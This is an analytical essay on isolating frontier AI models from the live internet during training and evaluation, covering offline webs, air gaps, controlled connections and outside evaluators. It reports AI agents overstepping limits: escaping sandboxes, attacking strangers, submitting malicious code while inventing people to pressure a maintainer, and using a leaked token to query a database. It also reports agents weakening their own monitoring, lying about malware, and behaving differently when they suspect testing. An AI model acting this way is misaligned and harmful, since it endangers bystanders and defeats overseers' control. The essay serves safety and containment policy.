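The rule had been operating for some time before the announcement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the model that got online on 20 September had escaped its new offline setting. That failure happened under an early form of the rule, and OpenAI responded by strengthening enforcement. The order of events in OpenAI's statement doesn't fit Clubic's explanation that the rule was a response to the slow shutdown that day.

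It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It also began covering large-scale attacks by its own models in its safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a run is safe enough to proceed.

### How a model uses the offline web

An offline web is a stored or simulated copy of websites that a model can search and use without connecting to the real ones. OpenAI's version combines a large collection of saved, indexed pages with simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. OpenAI needed one because its models still have to learn to browse, search and use applications.

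In a training task, a model might have to find out when a bridge opened. It enters a query in a search tool, as it would online, and the tool searches an index of stored pages and returns results. When the model chooses one, the browser loads the saved copy. The model may follow a link to another saved page before it submits its answer for grading.

Booking a ticket is harder to practise this way because the site has to respond to what the model enters. A simulated application can supply those responses, so the model can fill in and send a form without it reaching a real business. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, OpenAI said models can use its collection "without risk of affecting external systems", which is true as long as they stay within it.

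A stored web also has gaps, which can give a model a reason to leave. The September task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues in something the person had written. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* reports that the agent began looking for other search engines when its search tool produced no answer. Many of the year's earlier incidents also began with a task that the model couldn't complete in the normal way. A developer creates another such task each time it sets a question whose answer is on a page nobody saved. The developer can check before a run that the collection contains what each task requires. Making stored pages behave like the changing, unpredictable web is harder, and critics of isolation see this loss of realism as its main drawback for safety.

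### The layers and the links that remain

OpenAI surrounds a run with several barriers, so that if one fails, another should still prevent or limit the harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. The innermost barrier is the sandbox, which restricts what the model is allowed to do. The next is a virtual machine, software that imitates a separate computer and keeps the run away from the physical one. Network and cloud perimeters then block the whole cluster's route to the internet. According to ynet, OpenAI added two more blocks after the September escape and said that either one would have prevented it.

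OpenAI wants this boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. That is a much higher standard than stopping accidents, and it treats the model as a possible attacker.

In November, OpenAI said that the perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet. That sounds more complete than the arrangement Business Standard reported in October, which kept links for metrics, logging and authentication. Metrics show staff how a run is progressing, logs record what the model and the machines did, and authentication checks that a person or program has permission to use a system. OpenAI said complete isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

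A link that carries logs to the people supervising a run could let the model escape, but without it they may learn too late that the model is misbehaving. OpenAI has chosen to keep such links and secure them.

### Anthropic's suspension compared

Anthropic's pauses in August mostly concerned cybersecurity tests. Southern reported that on 9 October Anthropic extended its internet cutoff to all internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

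Anthropic's reported changes to training are meant to alter how a model behaves when it has an internet connection, whereas OpenAI's rule removes the connection. Anthropic is repairing the environments that rewarded workarounds and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 23 October 2026, for a rule already in use | 9 October 2026, extending an earlier cutoff |
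| Main activity covered | Training | Internal evaluations |
| Models covered | Frontier models | Models in internal evaluations |
| Substitute for the live web | Stored pages and simulated environments | Offline versions of some public tests; others dropped |
| Condition for ending it | Safeguards good enough to "justify broader internet access" | Proof that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

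The New Indian Express described Anthropic's limit as applying to its newest models, but Southern and The Tribune described a limit on internal evaluations in general. The difference matters because Claude Haiku 4.5, a lighter model, caused two of the October cases, and a rule for frontier models alone could miss cases like these.

Both policies also leave out everyday use inside the company. A ban on live access in evaluations would not have prevented one of Anthropic's October cases, which happened when a researcher there was using Claude Mythos 5 for work, not testing it. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and it used one to query the agency's database without paying the normal fee.

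OpenAI leaves this gap deliberately. Once a model has passed a safety review and entered internal use, employees may connect it to the wider internet, the company's messaging system and its code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and monitoring. But Clubic reported that two OpenAI agents doing internal programming work weakened the monitoring around them in early October. OpenAI said the agents had interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission to do this. The reasons for isolating a model in training apply almost as strongly to its first weeks of internal use, when the evidence about its behaviour is only slightly better.

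Neither company has set a measurable test for ending its policy, and each will decide for itself when the condition is met. At OpenAI, an internal safety group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. Both bodies are somewhat separate from the research teams, but they are still part of the organisation that wants its models back online.

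Other developers have said much less. Meta told TechCrunch in August that it was still investigating its own incident and would publish a retrospective once it had the facts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had got online through a leak in a sandbox run by the testing company Frontier Security. The TechCrunch article included no statement from Moonshot about isolation. TechCentral.ie reported in October that other industry leaders were tightening their security, but its only example was Anthropic. Coverage of the two companies' announcements mentioned no similar commitment from Google, xAI or any Chinese developer. According to IANS, Anthropic's disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, but a firm could do that and still train models on the live web.

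### What a true air gap would demand

The air gap that Biderman recommends would close even the links for logs and logins. Much of the expense would come from moving people. Clubic reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would mean research teams practically living inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI has said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which its models train. A researcher who can now correct a faulty task from another city would have to travel to the machines or send the correction to someone who works there.

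Staff would also have to download software on other machines, inspect each item and carry it in, because a model that practises programming has to install packages and the cluster's own systems need security updates. They could stock a large library in advance, but it would go out of date, and a capable model could then find flaws in the cluster that had already been fixed elsewhere.

Drives would have to carry training material in and results out, along with the finished weights if anyone wants to use the model elsewhere. Someone would need to check the contents of each drive and keep track of it, because a drive carrying weights out of the building would be a target for theft.

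Monitoring is the hardest part to reconcile with an air gap. A one-way device can send logs out without letting anything in, so supervisors elsewhere could still watch a run. But they couldn't send in an order to stop it, so somebody on site would have to act. Any automated system that intervenes would also have to run inside the cluster and use its computing capacity. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

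Adler questioned whether the security benefit would justify this burden for one company acting alone. He has a point if the aim is to reduce the total risk from AI development, since rivals could keep their models connected and move ahead. But a company's air gap protects outsiders from its own runs, whatever its competitors do. Hugging Face would have benefited from better isolation at OpenAI even if every other developer had kept its models online.

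The problem with one developer acting alone is also a reason for rules that apply to all of them. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that competition was lowering safety standards and that governments should regulate what happens inside laboratories during training and testing. Biderman doubted that companies would spend enough on containment until someone forced them to.

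### What OpenAI's measures have cost

The evidence on expense and delay comes from measures much weaker than an air gap. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two-week pause and the 11-day pause in September total about 25 days, although they covered different sets of models.

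Some safety research also had to wait. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first, while many other projects involving Astra remained paused. TechCentral.ie reported that the search for weaknesses used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements were slowing the release of new models.

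These figures are a poor guide to the burden of keeping a model offline. OpenAI spent the pauses repairing and testing its systems, and much of that work shouldn't need repeating for every run. Monitoring and attack tests will continue to use computing power, but OpenAI would probably want both even if its models had live internet access. OpenAI hasn't published figures for building the offline web or for any loss of skill in models that learn from it.

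Some useful precautions cost very little, and expense can't excuse a failure to check whether a supposedly sealed network is online. Yoon argued that an outside auditor would have found the open connection in Irregular's environment, and that even a meeting to go through a checklist would have been enough. A person familiar with Irregular's work told TechCrunch that the company's environments are continuously reviewed and tested, including by outsiders. If so, those reviews and tests missed the open connection.

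### Keeping researchers connected and models offline

Adler's objection is mainly about cutting off people, but the danger to outsiders comes from the model's internet connection. Developers can largely separate the two. Clubic reported that OpenAI's researchers still control experiments remotely, while the models see only the offline web. The anonymous OpenAI engineer who had complained that outsiders thought sandboxing was simple still called it tractable.

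The incidents in the earlier table give a rough idea of how much protection this arrangement could provide. In seven of the eight entries, a model used internet access that someone had allowed on purpose or left open by mistake, and removing that access would have prevented all seven. But in four of them the plan already ruled out internet access, so the developer or tester would also have had to check that the connection was actually closed. In another, the AI Security Institute chose to give the model live access, and a developer's rule for its own runs would not have covered that test.

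The remaining entry is the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the models got out through a permitted service. September's escape also began in a setting without live internet access. An air gap would have stopped both. A second independent barrier might have stopped them too. OpenAI's August design called for one, and the company said it added one after September.

Developers therefore seem able to prevent most of the incidents that an air gap would prevent, without moving researchers into data centres. The extra protection of an air gap matters most when a capable model attacks the boundary itself, so developers have good reason to consider one for tests in which they switch off a leading model's safeguards and tell it to break into practice networks. These tests need fewer people and less outside material than a large training run, so the staffing problem Adler described would be much smaller.

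## The case for a controlled live connection

People most often want a live connection for the same tests that seem to need an air gap most. Supporters of a live connection accept that models have harmed outsiders, but they argue that a developer that tests a model only in artificial conditions may not learn what it can do until the public has it. They think developers should control the connection instead of removing it.

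### The August debate

The disagreement became public in late August 2026. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) pointed out the oddity of some specialists' proposal to stop sealing test environments after models had got out of them.

Dan Lahav of Irregular made the main argument. He told Insurance Journal that testers have an obligation to establish what models can do, which is why he wants controlled connections for some of them. Irregular sells such tests to developers, and TNW warned that the company had a stake in the matter because its own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. OpenAI says Irregular is also preparing a white paper on how to contain such tests.

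Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security firm Quorum Cyber, was more fatalistic, saying that models were already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage was done. Past damage is a poor reason to risk more victims, though it is a good reason to look for existing ones. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that some might still be unknown.

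Cost can also push testers towards the internet. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cyber test that required models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A frontier developer dismissed the problem and told him its model could use the open internet to find new flaws itself. This would save the developer money, but the model would be searching for weaknesses in other people's software.

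By the end of August, developers were moving towards isolation. Anthropic began requiring isolated systems, with no internet access by default, for outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that testers must also monitor runs continuously and check whether tasks are impossible. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access. Both policies allow exceptions, so the practical dispute is now over which tests should get internet access and how tightly to control it.

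### What a sealed test may miss

Human attackers use the internet to look up manuals, download tools, rent servers and try to trick employees into helping them. A model on a sealed test network can do none of this unless the testers supply a substitute. If the model fails, the testers can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill or just a tool. Developers use these results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, so underestimating its abilities could lead them to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

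Simulated networks also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to tools. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a practice network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no cloud identity services, real users or ageing equipment, all of which could give an attacker more ways in. But it also had no security team to notice the intrusion, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections, so a more realistic version could have been either easier or harder to attack.

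Live access is more useful when a model fails and nobody knows why than when it succeeds in every run on a well-defended range. After consistent success, the developer already has ample reason to impose strict safeguards, and a live test would be unlikely to change that decision.

Even then, testers can provide much of the missing realism without a connection by copying tools, manuals and lists of known software flaws into the sealed range beforehand. Working online services and the people who use them are much harder to copy. The case for a live connection therefore depends mostly on the need to include those services and people, whom a mistake can hurt.

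### The AI Security Institute's July test

AISI's test of July 2026 applied the realism argument. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions available to a capable human attacker. Its job is to find risks before models reach the public, so it has a strong interest in pushing them to their limits. Another, more ordinary reason for allowing internet access was that the agents needed to download tools.

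The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in total, inside virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the practice networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. It did not cover how the agents could use the internet, so almost everything online was on neither list.

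Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one of Sol's 35. The overall figure of 8% therefore makes the test look safer than it was with Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the code and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers more than 34 hours.

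The agents also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. Sol reused a credential another developer's agent had left in public view. It also made attack files available from a server on the public internet, though the set-up didn't work and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

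AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer rejected the malicious code. According to the technical report, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Strangers still had to deal with false identities and decide whether a code change was an attack. AISI acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

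On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to monitor this evaluation as it ran.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But in other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and went outside the limits anyway.

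Willison found the lack of network restrictions more surprising than the attacks. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported similar criticism online, and the view that nobody should call a model "rogue" for hacking when its task was to hack. It also credited AISI with publishing some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents. The dates support the critics, since OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, four days before AISI's test began. AISI conceded that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

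### What the open connection revealed

The live test revealed behaviour that AISI had not anticipated. The institute said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against deceiving outsiders. Mythos 5 would have had nobody to deceive in a sealed range with no imitation outsiders, so AISI would probably not have seen this behaviour there.

AISI could nevertheless study the behaviour offline once it knew what to look for. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated security challenges that included people and projects outside the permitted targets. Another AI model simulated the responses to the tested model's commands, so no command reached a real machine. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Six of the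 eight models tested tried it at least once.

The live test also showed how a real maintainer and bystander responded. In a simulation, someone has to invent those reactions and may get them wrong. But one case is weak evidence of how other maintainers would react, and AISI observed people who had not agreed to take part.

These discoveries were incidental. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could fetch tools, and a well-stocked internal library might have met most of that need. All the runs had internet access, so the exercise also can't show how much worse the models would have done without it. The exercise makes a stronger case for putting simulated outsiders into sealed tests than for exposing real outsiders to the agents.

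AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened limits on internet access, and added monitoring that can block an action during a run and new checks on task design. Staff must now justify internet access, which was previously granted by default. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute could resume most evaluation work by 1 October. It still allows some internet access because it wants realistic tests.

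### Training on real websites

The argument for live connections in training is more about usefulness than danger. Developers sell agents that book travel, compare products and fill in forms. Real websites change their layouts, log visitors out, reject payment cards and cover the page with notices. A model that has practised only on saved pages may first meet these problems while working for a customer. Some agents also have to call other companies' software or respond to users, and saved pages can't replace that software or those users.

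Developers have made this argument more through their practices than in public debate. In May 2026, OpenAI gave some training runs filtered web access. It later decided that training could proceed without a live connection.

Reinforcement learning also makes live practice awkward, because a model attempts the same task many times. If the task is to reserve a table, a thousand attempts on a real website could leave a restaurant with a thousand false bookings. The table may also be taken between attempts, so the model could score lower for doing the same thing. A simulated booking site can reset after each attempt. A live connection is easier to justify when a model only has to read changing information, such as today's news or prices.

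### When a model notices the simulation

The remaining argument is that a model may recognise an artificial environment and behave differently in it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn when they are being evaluated. Evaluators then have to guess how a model that knows it is being watched would act elsewhere.

Such recognition can distort a result in either direction. A model may attack because it thinks its targets are fake and sees no victim, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave well because it suspects that its conduct is being tested, which makes it look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders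 much less often than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

The problem is serious and seems to be growing, at least in OpenAI's models, but it is less clear that a live connection would solve it. During the July test, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still described the real people it was attacking as simulated. OpenAI reports that models also suspect a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary work.

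Changing what Mythos 5 believed about its victim had little effect on its actions. The researchers resumed the July attack offline, with simulated responses, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had no connection to the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly when asked about this directly, yet it continued the attack in every run with all 16. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Offline tests can therefore reveal a great deal about Mythos 5, even if they are less reliable for GPT-6 Astra.

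Neither Chan nor the AISI researchers concluded that models should be tested on the open internet. Chan said tighter sandboxes, closer monitoring and earlier testing would help, though none would solve the underlying problem. AISI's researchers are trying to make their simulations more convincing.

Testers could help settle how much realism is at stake by giving the same model the same task and time limit, with half the runs on the live internet and half on an offline copy. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison in 2025 or 2026, for either cyber tests or training. The AISI investigation comes close, but it replays one live incident offline. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers several of the year's incidents, also offline. For the Hugging Face intrusion, it tests only the agents' initial decision to cooperate, because the break-in that followed depended on flaws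 in OpenAI's infrastructure that neither an offline test nor a live internet connection could reproduce.

Supporters of live access therefore have a plausible reason to expect different results from live and offline versions, but nobody has measured how different. This gap weakens the opposing case just as much, since nobody has shown that offline versions are good enough.

### How malware researchers handled the connection

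Malware researchers faced a similar choice years earlier and did not always choose isolation. They often study botnets, networks of infected computers that receive commands from a criminal's server. A malware sample cut off from the internet may receive no commands and do nothing, while one with unrestricted access may send spam or attack strangers' computers.

Christian Kreibich and colleagues described a compromise in 2011. Their system, GQ, ran live malware on a "farm" of machines. A gateway between the farm and the internet handled each connection that a sample tried to open according to a containment policy. It could let the traffic through, slow it down, block it, alter it, or redirect it to an imitation server inside the farm. A sample trying to send spam could then send its messages to a fake mail server and keep running, without anyone outside receiving them.

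The researchers began by blocking all traffic. They ran a sample, studied what it tried to send and allowed only the traffic they understood and considered safe, such as a request for orders. Then they ran it again and adjusted the policy. Each permission had to be as narrow as possible, so that a sample could fetch its orders but not carry them out against outsiders.

Christian Rossow and colleagues turned this kind of care into general guidelines in 2012. They reviewed 36 academic papers that relied on running malware and found that 71% described no safety precautions. Their guidelines advise researchers to consider internet access for realism, but to contain the malware and publish the containment policy. At a minimum, researchers should redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and suppress attacks meant to overload a service. They should also explain how containment may have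 affected the results. AI testers could adopt that last rule immediately, so that readers of a model's test scores would know what the model could reach.

The precedent supports controlled access, but the basic reason for a connection is weaker for AI agents than for malware. A model's skill is in its weights, whereas a botnet sample needs to reach its criminal operator's server before it will show its usual behaviour.

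A malware sample also tends to repeat a limited set of actions, so researchers can study those actions and write rules for them, but a capable agent can devise a new plan on every run. It can use the same GitHub connection to download a tool or to submit malicious code, so a rule that seemed narrow enough in earlier runs may be too broad for a later one.

A containment failure could also do more harm in AI tests than in malware research. Criminals have usually already released the malware that researchers study, so an escaped sample adds to an existing problem. An unreleased model with its safeguards off may expose outsiders to a capability they have never had to defend against. GQ's method of blocking all outside connections at first and then allowing one narrow kind at a time therefore suits AI tests well, but a policy that was safe for one model or task needs checking again for the next.

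### Designs between sealed and open

Recorded sites and stored software libraries are the options furthest removed from the real internet. They give a model realistic text, search results and tools, but no changing pages or human responses. Simulated users can provide some of what is missing. Outsiders face little danger as long as the sandbox contains the model. Testers should fill the library before the run to avoid relying on the kind of link that failed before the Hugging Face intrusion.

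Read-only access goes further and lets a model load current pages while blocking logins, forms and uploads. That would preserve much of the value of live research tasks. It would also have stopped the false police tip, which required a form. But a model that can only read can still overload a small site with requests or take information it has no right to see, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it queried a state agency's database without paying. Some websites also change something when a visitor opens a link, so a model could still alter a site with forms blocked.

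If a task requires outside actions, a person can approve each one before it leaves the sandbox. The model can then use real services almost as an ordinary user would. But this is slow. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and a reviewer can't study every step of many such runs. Tired reviewers may approve requests by habit or miss a plan whose steps look harmless separately, such as opening an account and then posting a comment. Approval works better when a task needs only a few outside actions and the reviewer can see what led to each.

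Attack tests are most realistic when run on live targets that have consented. A company could let a model try to break into its working systems, much as businesses already hire people to do. The test could include the cloud services, employees and security team that Zero Energy lacked. But the company can consent only for itself, and a successful attack might expose the data of customers, suppliers and others who share its servers. The testers would need to use accounts with invented data, warn the staff involved and agree in advance on when to stop.

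Listing the consenting targets in the prompt would not be enough. AISI named the networks that its agents could attack, and some agents went outside them. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The network should block every address except those of the consenting systems, which would also prevent a model from attacking a stranger with a name similar to the target's.

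All these designs need records and a way to shut the system down. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough network data and transcripts to identify a violation promptly. The Australian guidance also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsals of emergency shutdowns. These measures can shorten an incident but can't undo an email that has already reached someone, so they should supplement a restricted connection rather than replace it.

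One of the more limited designs appears to be enough for most of the proposed uses. A stored library can supply tools, and read-only access can supply current information. If an attack test needs real employees and working services, developers can look for an organisation willing to provide them. Few, if any, of the tasks in the 2026 incidents seem to have required giving a model unrestricted access to people and systems outside the developer.

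## Whether it matters who owns the systems

A developer can restrict a model's network connection on its own machines, on rented ones or in an outside evaluator's laboratory. The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July took place in a contractor's environment, which seems to suggest that developers should do their riskiest runs on their own systems.

### What a developer gains by running its own tests

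When a developer runs a test itself, one organisation sets up the network, keeps the logs and can stop the run. If it hires a contractor, the two companies divide those jobs, and each may assume the other has checked something. This happened with Anthropic and Irregular, which both believed the network was sealed.

News of a failure can also take days to pass between organisations. AISI contained its July incident on the 28th but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, OpenAI said. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had got online in its environment and that one had broken into a real website, six days after Anthropic found transcripts of similar attacks there. Until a developer hears about a failure, it can't check whether the same model is doing the same thing in other tests.

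When a contractor has several clients, one mistake can also affect all of them. Irregular was the testing firm in the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro. If each developer had built its own test environment, one wrong setting would have affected only that developer's tests. But three teams could then each have made mistakes, whereas Irregular could repair its environment for every client at once.

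Owning the hardware can also spare a developer from sharing it with strangers. Cloud providers often run several customers' work on the same physical machine, and a flaw in the software that separates them could let a model reach another customer's data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a more ordinary danger, in which a misconfigured test environment shared between projects leaks data to people who shouldn't see it. But a developer can avoid sharing without buying a data centre, since providers will reserve machines for one customer.

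### The trouble with keeping everything in-house

A developer that runs all its own tests may read ambiguous results generously because it wants to release the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) makes this argument for outside research and reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some blocked such research in their terms of service or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

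*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) argues that the speed, scale and commercial pressure of the work can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. OpenAI accepted much the same point in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In one case, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic owned the systems throughout, so this example supports bringing in outside people but not moving to outside machines.

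Specialist companies might also run the machines more securely. A large cloud provider can spread the cost of a big security team over many customers. OpenAI itself hosted the service that failed before the Hugging Face intrusion, while Modal said its own platform had not failed. That is only one comparison, and specialist evaluators have no better record than OpenAI. Irregular and AISI, which test models' hacking skills professionally, both let agents reach outsiders.

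Most frontier developers rent at least some of their computing, as OpenAI did from Microsoft in the architecture it published in 2024. Requiring them to own the hardware would disrupt much of their current work and favour the few companies with enough data centres of their own. The requirement would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can control the network settings and logs, and stop a run, on machines it leases.

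### Testing the claim on the 2026 incidents

The table below compares two hypothetical changes to each incident. In the first, the developer runs the same model on the same task, with the same intended connection, but on systems it controls. In the second, the run stays on the original systems but has no live internet access. The answers are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by the companies or their investigators. The table groups the Irregular cases together and adds OpenAI's escape of 20 September.

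| Incident | Would moving it to the developer's own systems have prevented it? | Would removing the live connection have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in Irregular's environment by Claude and OpenAI models | Perhaps; there would have been no misunderstanding between companies, but the developer could have made the same error | Yes, if someone had confirmed that the connection was closed |
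| OpenAI's training runs with filtered web access, May | No; OpenAI already ran them | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | No; it began in OpenAI's own research environment | Not by itself; the agents had no direct connection and got out through the package service |
| AISI's test, July | Probably not; a developer seeking the same realism could have opened the same connection | Yes |
| OpenAI's escape of 20 September | No; OpenAI already ran it | Yes, if someone had confirmed that the connection was closed |
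| Anthropic's cases disclosed in October | No; they arose in Anthropic's own tests and internal use | Yes, though some of the work may have needed the web |

Moving the run to the developer's own systems has a reasonable chance of helping only in the Irregular cases. Even there, the benefit would come from properly checking the connection, which Irregular or Anthropic could have done without moving the run. OpenAI's September escape also came from a configuration error, and it happened without a contractor.

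The Hugging Face intrusion is the main counterexample to the idea that ownership is a safeguard. OpenAI controlled the configuration, held the logs and could stop the run at any time, yet it let the test continue after the alert in June. The agents escaped through the service that OpenAI hosted internally, which weakens the possible defense that OpenAI didn't fully own the environment because the sandboxes were in the cloud.

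These cases can't establish which kind of owner fails less often, because developers run far more training and testing than their contractors do and nobody has published comparable counts of risky runs for each. The cases do show that a developer can have all the advantages of control and still harm outsiders.

### What outside evaluators need to see

If ownership alone does little for safety, it matters more who examines a model. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. They say outside evaluators can confirm a developer's results, add staff and skills, look for risks with different methods and give others more confidence in the model. This is informed opinion, and the report does not measure how much evaluators find. Google supported the project.

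How much evaluators find depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model itself, information about it and the time available for testing.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model requests and reads its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This can reveal a dangerous ability but is a poor way to rule one out. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts on average, an evaluator who tries a thousand times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing one.

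Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. For short answers, the evaluator can use these to estimate how likely a dangerous reply is without waiting for one to appear. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. If a little fine-tuning brings out a skill that prompting did not, the first test underestimated what the model could do.

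With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal activity, which may expose hidden behaviour that no set of questions would have triggered. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in ability, and white-box for the largest advances or when a release depends on the result. They think deeper access would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators would have more context and could repeat their tests.

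Evaluators also need information and time. If they know which tests the developer ran, and how, they can look for what the developer missed. More log-probabilities are of little help if they have no time to study them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers told Axios in July that they sometimes had days where they once had weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with capped use.

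Deeper access also lets a thief or a careless evaluator do more harm. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous form of access, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. They cite the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in 2023. Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone can use a model's answers to train an imitation.

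Charnock and colleagues' main answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Evaluators can visit the developer's premises or work through a programming interface (API), which passes their requests to the model and returns the results. Accounts should expire automatically and show each person only what their work requires, and logs should record what evaluators do. Tlaie and Farrell think on-site work is the most secure but see legal and political obstacles when the evaluator is foreign, because governments may fear espionage. Some technical alternatives are immature, such as computing on encrypted data, which is still far from practical for large language models.

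These precautions would do little for bystanders. Both works mainly aim to protect the developer's secrets and the model from people. Hurel and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which a model misbehaves on its own, and they published in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. They propose thorough rules for evaluators' passwords but no routine check that a model inside an evaluator's sandbox can't reach the internet.

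Tests with reduced safeguards, the kind behind the July breaches, don't require deep access to a model. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model without refusal training, and the ability to turn off filters, as black-box access. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol this way, using an API to reach both the final model and a "railfree" version. An evaluator can therefore test a dangerous model without holding its weights. But the sandbox that carries out the model's commands may still be on the evaluator's machines, so an arrangement that keeps the weights secure can leave outsiders exposed to the model's actions.

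### Evaluators inside the developer

Evaluators who need deep access have good reason to work on the developer's machines instead of asking for a copy of the model. Embedded evaluators do this. They belong to another organisation but work inside the developer for weeks or months, with some of the access an employee has. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit them.

Embedding also lets outsiders start their checks earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face intrusion that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so a check just before release would come too late. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, which supports his argument.

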